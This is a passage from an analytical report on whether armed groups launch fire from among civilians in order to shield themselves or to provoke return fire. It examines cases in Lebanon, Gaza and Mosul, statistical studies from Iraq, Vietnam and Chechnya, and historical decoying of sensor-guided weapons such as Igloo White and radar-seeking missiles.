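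Van Kappen recorded where Hezbollah had fired from but made no finding about why it chose that location. Two or three Hezbollah fighters had families in the compound, so they had an obvious reason not to want it shelled. They entered the compound themselves, though it is unclear whether they did so before or after the shelling. The mortar crew might have chosen its position because it trusted the UN flag to protect it, or because it lived in Qana and had an Israeli patrol within range.

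### Al-Fakhura Street, January 2009

During Israel's ground offensive in Gaza in January 2009, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees opened a school on al-Fakhura Street, in the Jabaliya refugee camp, as a shelter. It held 1,368 people on the afternoon of 6 January, when four Israeli mortar shells landed just outside.

Israel gave its fullest account six months later, in the government's *The Operation in Gaza*. According to this account, fighters from Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, fired 120 mm mortar shells at Israeli troops from a site 80 metres west of the school. The troops were about 3.5 kilometres away. The attack lasted almost an hour, with a round every few minutes. Mortar fire had injured 30 Israeli soldiers the day before. The troops detected where the shells were coming from and sent out scouts to confirm it. About 50 minutes into the attack, two independent sources confirmed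 the location. The troops checked that the target was at least 50 metres from the school and fired their own mortars five to ten minutes after the confirmation. By Israel's account, they killed five Hamas operatives and stopped the attack.

A United Nations fact-finding mission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone traced where the shells had landed. One hit a family's courtyard and killed 11 people, including four women and four girls. The other three hit the street, where around 150 people were going about their business, and killed at least 24 more. The four impacts spanned just over 100 metres.

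A UN Board of Inquiry had already separately investigated damage to UN premises. The United Nations' *Letter dated 4 May 2009 from the Secretary-General* (2009) summarises its finding that nobody had fired from inside the school, which contradicted Israel's first public statements. The Board could not determine whether anyone had fired from nearby, though most witnesses denied it in their statements. Goldstone's mission interviewed nine people who had been in the area, and none reported hearing fire before the Israeli shells landed. But journalists had found residents who did hear it, and the mission accepted, for the purposes of its report, that some firing may have taken place.

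It remains uncertain whether there was a mortar 80 metres from the school. Israel's changing account added to the uncertainty. Its spokespeople first placed the mortar inside the school and named two well-known militants among the dead. The mission found that one of them was a 13-year-old boy who was not a Hamas operative. An Israeli colonel later put the death toll at 12, including only three non-combatants, which is hard to reconcile with the deaths of eight women and girls from one family. According to The Jerusalem Post, the UN backed a claim that the shells struck the school itself, and corrected this after a Canadian newspaper showed that they had landed outside the gates.

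If Israel's account is right, its troops did much of what a careful owner should do. They held their fire for most of an hour, confirmed the target twice and kept a safety margin between the target and the school. But the Israeli government describes no check on who was in the street. The United Nations Board found that one shell had landed only 20 metres from the school, and pointed out that even an adequate distance from the building would not have protected the people around it.

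The choice of weapon added to the danger for bystanders, because a mortar shell harms anyone near where it lands. Goldstone's mission concluded that no reasonable commander would have fired mortars into a street that busy, and doubted that an army with helicopters and jets had nothing more accurate available within 50 minutes. Israel later answered that the unit had no air support at the time. The Board thought a precisely targeted missile would have been the least dangerous response, but could not tell whether one had been available.

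Israel's account doesn't fit well with an attempt to provoke return fire. By that account, the mortar crew stayed for nearly an hour and five operatives died. A crew that wanted to draw fire onto a crowded street could have fired a few rounds and left. The crew may have expected the school to protect it, or underestimated how quickly the Israelis would find the mortar.

### The argument over Hezbollah's launch sites in 2006

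Israel and Hezbollah fought again in July and August 2006. Afterwards, they and outside investigators disagreed about where Hezbollah had launched from throughout the war. Israeli officials said Hezbollah routinely hid among civilians and blamed it for most of the Lebanese civilian deaths.

Human Rights Watch investigated more than 94 Israeli attacks that killed 510 civilians and 51 Hezbollah fighters, almost half of the Lebanese who died in the war. It found that Hezbollah had fired the vast majority of its rockets from positions it had prepared outside villages. It found no sign of Hezbollah fighters or weapons at the sites of most of the deadly air strikes it examined.

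Israeli radar located some launch sites once the rockets were in the air, and artillery crews fired shells and cluster munitions across the area, hoping to hit the launch crews as they escaped. In *Hezbollah Conduct during the War*, Human Rights Watch took the heavy shelling of orchards, tobacco fields and empty valleys as one sign that many of the rockets had come from those places.

On the night of 18 July, Hezbollah fired rockets from inside the village of Aitaroun, 100 to 150 metres from a house belonging to the Awada family. About two and a half hours later, an Israeli aircraft bombed the house, killing nine members of the family, six of them children. Some of the Awadas had moved into the house from the edge of the village because Hezbollah had been launching rockets near their other home. If the strike was a response to the launches, it came far too late to catch a mobile launcher.

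A Hezbollah fighter told the researchers that a truck carrying a rocket launcher broke down in the village of Zebqine while its crew was driving it from one valley to another. Israeli drones soon found it, and aircraft destroyed it along with four empty houses. The launcher would have looked to a drone operator much like one parked among houses on purpose.

The strongest evidence of shielding concerned launches near UN observation posts. According to the peacekeeping force's records, Hezbollah fired rockets from close to the posts almost every day, and Israel often fired back. On 19 and 20 July, ten Israeli shells fell inside one UN position and four inside another. Human Rights Watch suggested that Hezbollah may have chosen these sites because the posts stood on hills, which are good places to fire from, because the peacekeepers' presence made it harder for Israel to respond, or for both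 reasons. Since the same hills offered both advantages, the researchers could not tell how much each motive mattered, even with a record of nearly every launch.

An Israeli research team reached a very different conclusion in *Declassified Report on Hezbollah's Use of Civilians As Human Shields* (Erlich, 2006). The team had support from Israeli military intelligence and from the armed forces' operations staff, spokespeople and lawyers. It used aerial photographs, video and the testimony of captured Hezbollah fighters, according to Scripps Howard News Service (2006). The team attributed both of the motives in the worked example to Hezbollah. It wrote that Hezbollah had put its military infrastructure in populated areas to gain a kind of immunity from attack, and would also gain a propaganda advantage from portraying Israel as attacking civilians (quoted on the blog Israel Matzav in *More on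 the Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center report*, 2006). Immunity comes first in this account, and propaganda is an extra benefit if Israel fires anyway.

Both sides chose their evidence selectively. Erlich's team used material that one party to the war had collected and declassified, and told Fox News that the study could answer human rights groups' allegations. Prisoners also have reason to tell their captors what they want to hear. Human Rights Watch said that Israel's drone footage of fighters firing from buildings did not show whether anyone lived in them.

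Human Rights Watch chose to investigate attacks that had killed people. Its researchers could show that most of those deaths did not happen beside a launcher, which answers the Israeli claim about who caused them. But a sample of deadly attacks provides little evidence about successful shielding, because when the other side holds its fire because a launcher is among houses, nobody dies and there is nothing to investigate. Hezbollah also removed wrecked launchers from many sites before outsiders could see them. The Israeli military replied that it had tried to prevent casualties by urging civilians to leave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli criticized for attacks in Lebanon war*.

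### Mosul, March 2017

The word "bait" entered the official record with a case in Mosul that involved snipers instead of a rocket launcher. On 17 March 2017, two snipers on the upper floor of a house fired on Iraqi troops who were fighting the Islamic State group (ISIS) in the al-Jadida district. The troops asked for an air strike, the US-led coalition approved it, and an American aircraft dropped one 500-pound guided bomb. The building collapsed, killing more than 100 civilians sheltering on the lower floors.

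US Central Command published its findings in May 2017. Its investigators concluded that the bomb had set off a much larger quantity of explosives that ISIS had put in the house, and that neither the coalition nor the Iraqi troops had known about the civilians. Some local residents disputed that there were any such explosives.

At the end of March, a coalition spokesman had said that ISIS, as well as using civilians as shields, was smuggling them into buildings out of the coalition's sight and trying to bait the coalition into attacking. He cited new video of fighters forcing civilians into a building. The video came from a later incident, so it can't show what the two snipers in al-Jadida intended.

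The spokesman's reasoning is still useful because it rests on something investigators can check. Civilians deter an attack only if the attacker knows they are there. ISIS had relied on this the previous summer in Manbij, in northern Syria, where it put civilians into a convoy of 500 vehicles. Dunlap recounts that several hundred fighters escaped because the Pentagon did not fire for fear of hitting the civilians. Fighters who hide civilians from an attacker that would otherwise spare them aren't using them as a shield. In the worked example, an opponent could likewise get a careful owner to fire into the yard by hiding the residents.

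The attacker didn't know civilians were in the building, but that doesn't prove anybody hid them. Families under bombardment go indoors, often to the lowest floor, without anyone forcing them. To show baiting at al-Jadida, investigators would need evidence that the fighters brought the residents there or kept them out of sight, and that they wanted the building hit.

### Later wars in Gaza

A Gaza case from 2014 resembles al-Fakhura. Israeli soldiers responded with mortars to anti-tank missile fire, which the Israeli military said came from fighters operating next to a school. The military said that a single stray shell had hit the school's courtyard and that the courtyard was empty. Seven witnesses disputed this in interviews with Human Rights Watch. Witnesses described at least four shells landing in and around the compound, and one said most of the dead had been in the middle of the courtyard.

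Since the war began in October 2023, Israeli officials have accused Hamas of both shielding and provocation. The IDF's *The War Against Hamas* describes civilians as Hamas's shield against attack and their deaths as "pawns in a propaganda campaign". In a briefing on 2023 to 2025, the Israeli government describes the population's suffering as part of a strategy to provoke international outrage. These are one side's claims about the other's strategy, and should carry much less weight than an investigation that traces a particular launch to a particular return shot.

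### What would show the opponent's intent

The best evidence of why crews launched from among civilians would be an order, or a candid statement by someone who chose a launch site. Goldstone's mission had very little such evidence for Gaza in 2009. Armed groups would not meet it, the Gaza authorities said they knew nothing about the groups' tactics, and residents were reluctant to talk, possibly because they feared reprisals. The mission had to rely on interviews by the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, in which fighters gave different accounts. One from the militant group Islamic Jihad said that he and his comrades stayed away from houses when they could, but often could not. Three others said that crews launched close to homes in the hope that the civilians nearby would deter Israel from responding.

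Some of the fighters' statements suggest that they launched from among civilians to shield themselves, and others that they did so out of necessity. None of them said they wanted Israel to return fire. The United Nations mission found indications that armed groups had launched rockets from urban areas, but no direct evidence that they did so specifically to shield the launchers. Fighters would presumably be even less willing to admit to provoking return fire than to shielding, since they would be telling their neighbours that they had meant to get them killed.

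Investigators can also ask whether the crew could have launched from somewhere else. Hezbollah clearly could have in 2006, since it had spent six years preparing positions in the valleys, and Human Rights Watch used this to show that launching from villages was usually avoidable. In Gaza, groups launched from populated areas more often after Israeli troops had taken the open ground. The United Nations mission noted that by then most or all of the places the groups could still reach were urban. If a crew passes up a good empty site, it probably wants civilians nearby, but investigators must still determine whether it wants them for protection or to draw return fire.

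How long a crew stays at the launch site may help show whether it is using civilians for protection or trying to draw return fire onto them. A crew that relies on civilians for protection has a reason to remain beside them. A crew that wants the return fire to hit only civilians has a reason to leave at once, but so does any crew that wants to survive. Staying, as the mortar crew did in Israel's account of al-Fakhura, is therefore more informative than leaving. A change in the owner's policy might be the most informative test. If an owner publicly stops firing into populated areas, as the African Union's force in Mogadishu eventually did in large part, an opponent that wanted return fire loses its reason to launch there, while one that wanted protection has more reason to.

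Publicity after civilian deaths is weak evidence that a group planned them, because any group will use such deaths against the side that caused them. Silence is weak evidence of the opposite, because a group can pressure families not to speak. In 2006, an Israeli strike in a Lebanese village killed a man and his daughter. Their neighbour's basement held a Hezbollah weapons store that nobody had told them about. After their relatives complained, Hezbollah threatened to withhold compensation, and the family stopped speaking publicly.

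On this evidence, fighters' own words give some direct support to shielding, and many launches are explained by fighters using whatever ground was available. The evidence for provocation is mainly claims by the side that returned fire. Provocation may not be rare, since investigators seldom looked for it and it would be hard to prove, but the inquiries into Qana and al-Fakhura did not establish that an opponent had lured an army into killing civilians.

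Some residents blamed the people who launched from beside them, which would make provocation less useful to an opponent. A survivor in Aitaroun said that the fighters should have stayed out of the village. Leaders in another Lebanese village, Hadatha, banned launches from inside it because they expected the launches to bring catastrophe. In northern Gaza, residents stopped fighters from entering a garden beside their building. Others didn't dare to object. One landowner let fighters use his land because members of an armed group had shot his father in the leg for resisting them. These few interviews can't show whether return fire on balance gained the groups support.

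A commander with two minutes to decide will rarely know what the crew wants, but can often decide without knowing, because the people near the launcher are in the same danger whether the crew is baiting the owner, using them as cover or waiting for repairs. Intent matters more for predicting what the opponent will do after it sees whether the owner fires.

### People in the chain

The checks took 15 minutes at Qana and, by Israel's account, nearly an hour at al-Fakhura, far longer than in the American example. The extra time did not protect the civilians, because the officers spent it checking where the launcher was and how far it was from a UN building. At Qana they said they didn't know the compound was full of refugees, and at al-Fakhura the people who died were outside the building that the safety margin was meant to protect. An opponent could have exploited either procedure by launching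 near a crowd but far enough from the marked building to pass the check.

We can't estimate from these cases how often human judgement prevents such deaths, because investigators go where people have died. When an officer looks at a map and refuses to fire, there is little for an inquiry to examine. Manbij is known mainly because so many fighters got away.

It is also hard to say what an automatic weapon would have done in the same places. With a rule to fire at every point of origin, it could have shelled the mortar near the Qana compound at 13:52, before the peacekeepers had moved many people under cover. It would not have deliberately shifted its fire to the compound, as the human crew may have done. At al-Fakhura, it could have fired almost an hour earlier, perhaps killing the attacking crew after their first round and perhaps hitting an equally busy street. If the attackers had survived,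 the weapon would have fired again after each new round it tracked. None of these cases isolates the effect of automation, because nobody ran the same engagement with and without people in the chain.

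## Statistical studies: does drawing fire onto civilians pay?

In the worked example, an opponent with an expensive launcher gains from provocation only if it values each civilian death at more than 0.375. Nobody can measure that value directly, but researchers have measured what happened to armed groups after the other side killed civilians or fired on places where civilians lived. Four such studies cover the wars in Iraq, Vietnam and Chechnya. The armed groups gained in Iraq and Vietnam, but in Chechnya they attacked less after Russian shelling.

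In all three wars, people made the decision to fire, though in Vietnam a computer-generated score influenced where they dropped bombs. The studies don't separate deaths that an armed group deliberately brought about from other deaths, so they can't show how often anyone tried provocation. They can help show whether an opponent benefits when the owner kills civilians.

### Iraq: attacks in the weeks after civilian deaths

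*Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) quotes a young Iraqi who told the New York Times in 2004 that American return fire missed the attackers and hit only civilians, and that Iraqis hated the Americans for it. Condra and Shapiro tested whether civilian deaths had military consequences, using weekly data from Iraq's 104 districts between February 2004 and February 2009. The data cover almost 169,000 insurgent attacks on the US-led coalition and Iraqi government forces, and include civilian death figures from Iraq Body Count, a nonprofit that compiles reports from the media, hospitals and morgues.

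Heavy fighting kills civilians and also tends to continue the following week, so a simple correlation between civilian deaths and later attacks would prove little. Condra and Shapiro argue that once you account for how violent a district has recently been, chance largely determines whether a stray round kills someone. They therefore grouped weeks by the level and trend of attacks in the district over the previous month or so, and compared weeks with more and fewer civilian deaths within each group.

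Each civilian killed by the coalition predicted 0.16 more insurgent attacks per 100,000 residents in the following week. A typical incident killed two people, or about 0.9 extra attacks in an average-sized district. The increase lasted two to five weeks. Later attacks fell when insurgents killed civilians while attacking soldiers, but in this comparison the fall was small enough to be chance.

The size of the coalition effect is much less certain than its direction. Condra and Shapiro also ran a regression on week-to-week changes and found 0.0027 extra attacks per death, about one-sixtieth of the 0.16 in their other estimate. If return fire killed eight people in an average district, as in the apartment-building example, there would be 3.5 extra attacks the next week by the larger estimate and 0.06 by the smaller. One of their tests also gave some reason to suspect that coalition units killed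 more civilians when they expected more attacks, though there was less reason to suspect this after Condra and Shapiro dropped district-weeks with no good match.

Condra and Shapiro think the extra attacks happened because residents stopped informing on insurgents. A single tip could lead to a raid that crippled a local group for weeks, so even a few residents staying silent could lead to more attacks. Condra and Shapiro had no data on tips, but Shaver and Shapiro later obtained declassified records for *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (2016). They found that coalition forces received fewer tips after inadvertently killing civilians.

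The increase came from roadside bombs and close-range attacks with weapons such as rifles. Rocket and mortar attacks fell after the coalition killed civilians. Rocket crews can fire from far away, so they depend less on neighbours keeping quiet. Insurgents may have returned to riskier methods once fewer people were informing on them. An owner who judged a counter-fire weapon by the number of rockets launched at the base could therefore think it was working while attacks on patrols increased.

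### Vietnam: hamlets on either side of a rounding line

Commanders tend to bomb places where insurgents are already strong. Those places would probably have more insurgents than other places afterwards even if the bombs had no effect, so researchers need a way to separate the effect of bombing from the reasons for it.

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, studied more than 10,000 hamlets (small settlements) across all of South Vietnam. They had the location of almost every bomb load dropped and repeated ratings of whether the government or the communist insurgents, the Viet Cong, controlled each hamlet. Over six months, heavier bombing led to more Viet Cong control. The result held under several methods, including comparisons of similar hamlets.

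One of those methods depends on an assumption that is hard to believe. According to *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017), Kocher and colleagues used insurgent strength in July and August 1969 to predict which hamlets the Americans would bomb in September, and then related the predicted bombing to insurgent strength that autumn. This works only if earlier insurgent strength affected later strength solely through bombing.

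Dell and Querubin found a better source of variation in how the Americans rated hamlets. Every quarter, a computer used the answers to 169 questions about security, politics and the economy to give each hamlet 19 component scores between 1 (very insecure) and 5 (very secure). It rounded each score to a whole number and combined the rounded scores into a single rating. Air force planners used this rating, along with other information, to decide where to send bombers.

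The rounding helps because it can give practically identical hamlets different ratings. Suppose there were only two components. A hamlet scoring 4.7 and 4.5 gets two fives and a final rating of 5. Another scoring 4.7 and 4.49 gets a five and a four, which the computer combines into a 4. Planners were more likely to bomb the hamlet rated less secure.

This method, called a discontinuity design, compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, where it is close to chance which side a case falls on. If the hamlets just below the line later have more insurgents, the extra bombing is the most likely reason. Nobody could have deliberately moved a hamlet across the line, because the computer never printed the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin reconstructed them from old data tapes and uncatalogued military documents. They also checked a 1969 trial in which the computer calculated the ratings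 but planners didn't receive them. During that trial, hamlets just below the line got no extra bombing.

After the trial and until the Americans withdrew, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near homes was 4.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below the line than in those just above it. The average hamlet had such strikes in 26% of months. Dell and Querubin estimated the effect of bombing itself by, in essence, dividing the difference in later insurgent activity by the difference in bombing.

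Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an average of 38%. It also raised the monthly chance of a Viet Cong attack by 9 points and lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. The squads consisted of local people, so fighters moving in from elsewhere can't explain the increase.

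These numbers are less precise than they look. The study compares hamlets that differed by 4.4 points in bombing, but its headline estimates describe a difference about six times as large. For guerrilla squads, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 49 points. The estimates also apply only to hamlets where the rating affected whether planners bombed them. Planners with good intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever its rating, and the effect there may have been different.

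Planners scheduled most of this bombing in advance rather than in response to fire, and more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not based on real-time intelligence. But the American rules of engagement allowed forces to attack a village without warning if any fire came from its vicinity. This policy is close to Rule A, in which the owner ignores civilians, and the Viet Cong could have exploited it by firing a few shots from a village and leaving.

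The rating also created a feedback loop. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next rating and made planners more likely to bomb it again. An automatic weapon could enter the same loop if its targeting rule made it fire more readily after recent attacks and its fire led to more attacks.

### Chechnya: shelled villages and their matches

*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) found the opposite in the second Chechen war. Lyall studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on or near towns and villages between 2000 and 2005, which killed at least 265 people. Most of the strikes came from a base where soldiers fired at random times to make it dangerous for insurgents to move around. Many of the others came from a base where soldiers often fired while drunk or by accident.

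Lyall matched each place that the Russians shelled with a similar one that they did not shell at the time. On 5 June 2005, for example, they shelled Sharo-Argun, a poor mountain village of 540 people. Lyall paired it with Guni, another poor mountain village, with 710 people. Both were in areas linked to the same rebel commander. Neither had a Russian garrison, and neither had seen an insurgent attack or a Russian search operation in the previous 90 days.

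In shelled villages, the average number of attacks fell from 2.11 in the 90 days before a strike to 1.50 in the 90 days after it. In the matched villages, it fell from 2.15 to 2.05 over the same periods. The shelled villages therefore had about 0.51 fewer attacks than if they had followed the same trend as the matched villages, a reduction of 24%. Attacks did not rise in neighbouring villages, which suggests that the insurgents hadn't just moved there.

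Matching can only account for differences the researcher has recorded. If gunners chose villages for an unrecorded reason that also affected later attacks, the comparison would be misleading. Lyall argues that the choice was close to random, but a writer on the blog Duck of Minerva doubted that the shelling was truly random.

Lyall suggests that shelling may have turned villagers against the insurgents, who could not protect them and whose presence put them in danger. Villagers could then have pressed the fighters to stop or gone over to the government. But the study has no data on whom villagers blamed. The explanation is also a little awkward because, if the Russians fired at random, villagers could not have made themselves safer by persuading the insurgents to stop attacking, although they may have believed they could.

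Random shelling also differs from provocation because it arrives regardless of what an opponent does, so the opponent can't draw it. Lyall's result is evidence about how insurgents fare after shelling, but it doesn't show how villagers react when they see someone launch a rocket from next door and then see the return fire arrive. Lyall also stresses that this kind of shelling is a war crime, and that the study can't show whether a less violent approach would have reduced attacks more.

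### Whom residents blame

Dell and Querubin cite a survey by Lyall, Blair and Imai that asked people in Afghanistan more directly about the two sides. People harmed by US-backed forces supported the Taliban more and the government less, while those harmed by the Taliban did not turn against it as strongly. An opponent in that position can benefit from drawing return fire onto civilians, because the weapon's owner loses more support by harming them than the opponent does.

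In Vietnam, the Americans tried to shift the blame to the Viet Cong. One leaflet warned villagers that the Viet Cong hid among women and children to fire on troops and aircraft, and that such villages could expect "death from the sky". Another told people to ask the Viet Cong to leave, though unarmed villagers could hardly force them to. Many Vietnamese thought the rules deeply unjust. Nobody tested the effect of the leaflets separately, but bombing still strengthened the Viet Cong overall.

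Blame may be easier to shift in other ways. *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties* (Condra and Shapiro, 2014) describes later research which found that telling people their country suffered more violence than its neighbours could reduce support for violent groups. This does not show that a family could be persuaded to blame the people who parked a launcher outside for the shell that hit their home.

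Restraint may also affect opinion. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between US Army and Marine Corps regions in Vietnam. The Army relied heavily on firepower, while the Marines put more effort into local security and aid. On the Marine side, people had more favourable views of the United States and the South Vietnamese government, and the Viet Cong attacked less. Other differences between the two services may have contributed.

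These results concern people living in the war zone and fire ordered by humans. They don't show how voters or governments abroad would react, or whether residents would blame a weapon's owner more or less if a machine had decided to fire.

### Why the results disagree

The studies may disagree partly because Lyall counted attacks, while Kocher and colleagues measured control. Kocher and colleagues point out that insurgents may have no need to attack in a village they already control, so fewer attacks don't always mean a weaker insurgency. This probably doesn't fully explain Chechnya, where the insurgents had shrunk from more than 10,000 fighters to 750 at most by 2005, although many things besides shelling could have caused that.

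The groups were also organised differently. Chechen fighters mostly operated in small groups based in particular villages, where their neighbours could put pressure on them. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from North Vietnam, so an angry village had much less influence over them. Kocher and colleagues suggest that this is one reason their result differs from Lyall's.

Local politics and geography mattered even within Iraq. In Condra and Shapiro's regression, the increase in attacks appeared in mostly urban districts and was clearest in areas with a mix of ethnic and religious groups. They suggest that more residents of mixed areas were undecided about whom to help, and that insurgents had more trouble identifying informers in cities. In their matched comparison, the increase was even larger in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular.

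The studies' different time spans don't explain the contrast between Iraq and Chechnya very well. Attacks in Iraq rose within a week, and insurgents in Chechnya who responded to shelling were most likely to do so in the first two weeks, well within Lyall's 90 days. Duration does affect how much an opponent gains. Dell and Querubin cite earlier work by Condra and colleagues linking civilian deaths to more insurgent violence over six weeks to six months in Afghanistan, but not in Iraq. Shapiro said that avoiding two such incidents in an average Afghan district would mean one fewer attack over the next six weeks, according to RFE/RL.

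### What an opponent could gain

On balance, these studies support the premise that an opponent can gain when the owner's fire kills civilians, at least where residents already distrust the owner and can help the opponent by staying silent or joining it. Dell and Querubin provide the strongest evidence, because the rounding removes most of the doubt about cause and effect. Lyall's study is a good reason not to assume that opponents gain everywhere. None of the estimates can be converted into the worked example's value per death without knowing how much an opponent values an extra attack or another village under its control. With a cheap launcher, though, even a small gain per death would make provocation worthwhile under Rule A.

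An opponent can also choose where the deaths happen. Lyall notes that insurgents may attack in areas they don't yet control in order to provoke the state into overreacting there. The state then punishes people who had not supported the insurgents, which may push them towards the insurgents. If it doesn't, the insurgents have lost little, because those residents weren't helping them anyway.

Opponents may also try provocation where it will lose them support. Researchers with years of records still disagree about its effects, and a local commander has much less evidence. The commander may expect residents to blame the weapon's owner because they did so in another war, or may care more about reactions abroad than about the people in the building. Residents are exposed to the return fire even if the group has misjudged how they will react.

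## Field record: automated systems that were baited or deceived

In the wars covered so far, people decided every shot. Since the 1960s, opponents have also faced systems in which a sensor and a rule handle much of the targeting. They have hidden from these systems, fed them false targets and sent more targets than the defender could handle. How relevant each case is to autonomous weapons depends on what a person still had to do between the sensor detecting a target and the weapon firing.

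### Igloo White and the Ho Chi Minh Trail

From late 1967 to 1972, the United States ran a sensor network called Igloo White along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle roads and paths in Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. Most of the network's 20,000 or so sensors detected sound or ground vibrations. Aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where analysts used two IBM computers to work out a convoy's speed and where it would be next. Strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004).

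The analysts looked for sensors along a road going off in sequence, as they would when trucks drove past. Under a scheme that began in November 1969, a fighter pilot and an intelligence officer watched the signals on screens, compared neighbouring sensors and could ask a colleague to listen to the sound. If they believed trucks were coming, they chose an aiming point and a time and passed both to the aircraft. Brigadier General William Evans, who was responsible for the Air Force's use of sensors, said in 1971 that crews dropped weapons covering a wide area because "we never actually 'see' the trucks".

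Officers decided where and when to drop the bombs, although Responsible Statecraft's *Strangling the terminator in its cradle* says computers did. But at night the officers had little to go on except the sensors, so an opponent who could produce a convincing sequence of signals might have fooled them as well as the computers.

The stories of how the North Vietnamese deceived the sensors are famous but poorly sourced. Responsible Statecraft mentions recordings of truck ignitions and buckets of urine but gives no source. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that soldiers hung the buckets in trees and drove animals up the trail, but it doesn't mention recordings. A history of special operations from RAND, an American research organisation, describes tape-recorded truck noises and bags of urine, citing two earlier books for both. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), a history published by the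 Air Force, is more careful. It says that once soldiers knew roughly where a sensor was, they could destroy it, avoid it or deceive it, "perhaps" by playing a recording of trucks.

Urine could have fooled only the small number of sensors that detected people by their scent. Animals could certainly have set off the seismic sensors, but wind, thunder and frogs already did, and the analysts were used to filtering out false alarms.

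Captured soldiers and defectors described simpler methods to American interrogators. Troops marching down the trail had orders to walk slowly, whisper anything important and cut firewood instead of breaking it. When they found a sensor, they burned it, stabbed it with a bayonet or jammed its antennae into the ground. None of these men worked with the truck convoys, so their silence about recordings proves little. Still, there is good evidence that the North Vietnamese hid from sensors and destroyed them, while the use of recordings is plausible but anecdotal. None of the accounts gives a date, a place or a number of bombs wasted.

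In July 1971, the centre began allowing strikes in certain areas on the basis of sound alone. Previously, someone had to check first with photographs or from an aircraft. The new rule would have been especially easy to exploit with a tape recorder. That month's records show 40 assessments under the rule and two strikes, with unknown results.

#### What the bombing achieved

The RAND history describes soldiers scattering petrol-soaked rags along the trail to make pilots believe they had hit something. This took advantage of the Air Force's practice of measuring success largely by counting the trucks it destroyed or damaged. The Air Force claimed about 6,000 in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the one after. Senate staff pointed out in 1971 that the previous year's claims greatly exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed North Vietnam had. American intelligence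 agencies discounted the pilots' claims by 75%, although an Air Force historian later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported.

Major General Alton Slay, who ran operations for the air force command responsible for the trail, didn't think anyone could prove that the sensor-guided night strikes had destroyed "a single truck". By mid-January 1970, nobody had been able to observe the results of 64% of the strikes by the faster aircraft in that scheme. So little is known about what the bombs hit that it is impossible to work out how many were wasted because of deception.

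The North Vietnamese gained more clearly from American habits. Nalty recounts that daytime aircraft flew home in the late afternoon, around when ground crews changed shifts, but the gunships that hunted trucks at night had to wait for darkness. During the last campaign, convoys moved in the few hours between and were fairly safe. They didn't need to fool the sensors, which could still report the trucks, because few aircraft were there to attack. The Air Force also bombed much the same choke points every dry season, so the North Vietnamese knew where to put their repair crews and anti-aircraft guns.

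#### An early attempt to find guns by sound

In 1972, the same centre tried to locate North Vietnamese artillery around the cities of Hue and Quang Tri. This effort may be the closest historical parallel to the weapon in the apartment-building example, because it calculated a point of origin for a computer-assisted response. When three sensors picked up the same shot, a technician measured the delays between the detections and the computer calculated where the sound had come from. That usually took up to 20 minutes, and converting the result into coordinates the aircraft could use took up to ten more.

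Between June and September, the Air Force planted more than 700 sensors for this purpose, at an estimated cost of $5.2 million. According to Nalty, the sensor data led to 267 requests for reconnaissance and, combined with observers' sightings, to 204 air strikes. Seven guns were claimed as destroyed or damaged, but nobody could verify that the sensor data had led to the destruction of any.

The project could fail without any action by an opponent. Its developers had warned that they had never tested it amid battle noise, which might drown out the guns. Connecting the computer directly to a weapon would have saved the Air Force at most the last ten minutes of the half-hour, because people still had to find the shot on tape and measure the delays before the computer could calculate anything. It would also have removed the observers who could check whether there was a gun at the coordinates.

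None of these accounts of Igloo White describes anyone placing a truck, a recording or a gun near a village so that the Americans would bomb it. The North Vietnamese wanted to get their supplies through, and drawing bombs onto empty jungle served that purpose.

### Radar-seeking weapons over Kosovo

Some missiles home in on a radar's transmissions. NATO aircrews fired hundreds of them at Yugoslav air defences during the 1999 Kosovo war. A person decided to launch each missile, which then followed the signal without any information about what surrounded the transmitter.

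Yugoslav crews protected themselves mainly by leaving their radars off or using them only briefly. Some veterans have described setting out old radar equipment as decoys. Popular stories about microwave ovens being used the same way are much harder to substantiate. There is no reliable public count of how many missiles the decoys attracted.

The effect of switching off radars is easier to see. NATO could confirm destroying only three of about 25 mobile SA-6 batteries. But a battery with its radar off has trouble hitting anything, and NATO lost only two piloted aircraft in 78 days of bombing. In the terms of the worked example, the missiles deterred Yugoslav crews from using their radars even when they didn't destroy the radars.

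On 28 April 1999, one of these missiles hit a civilian home in a suburb of Sofia, Bulgaria, a country that was not at war. Nobody was hurt. NATO said that a pilot had fired it in self-defence at a Yugoslav radar and that it had gone astray. Nothing suggests that the Yugoslavs planned this or could have planned it.

Scharre recounts a contrasting incident from the same month, in which an American crew attacked a suspected radar site in Serbia with a weapon that an officer steered by camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed the church clearly and nothing anyone could positively identify as a radar.

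A radar-seeking missile would have been safer in one respect, because it would have headed for the church only if something there was transmitting. But if an opponent had put a transmitter in the steeple, the missile would have had no image to show that it was heading for a church.

The wide-area surveillance radars used over Kosovo would also have been a poor basis for automatic fire. According to RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, they could detect moving vehicles but had very little ability to tell military ones from civilian ones. If a weapon had fired automatically at whatever the radars detected, an opponent could have exploited it by moving among ordinary traffic.

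### Harpy and the radar on the school roof

The Israeli Harpy is more autonomous than the missiles used over Kosovo. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) describes its targeting rule as detecting a radar signal, checking a database to see whether the radar is friendly, and attacking if it is not.

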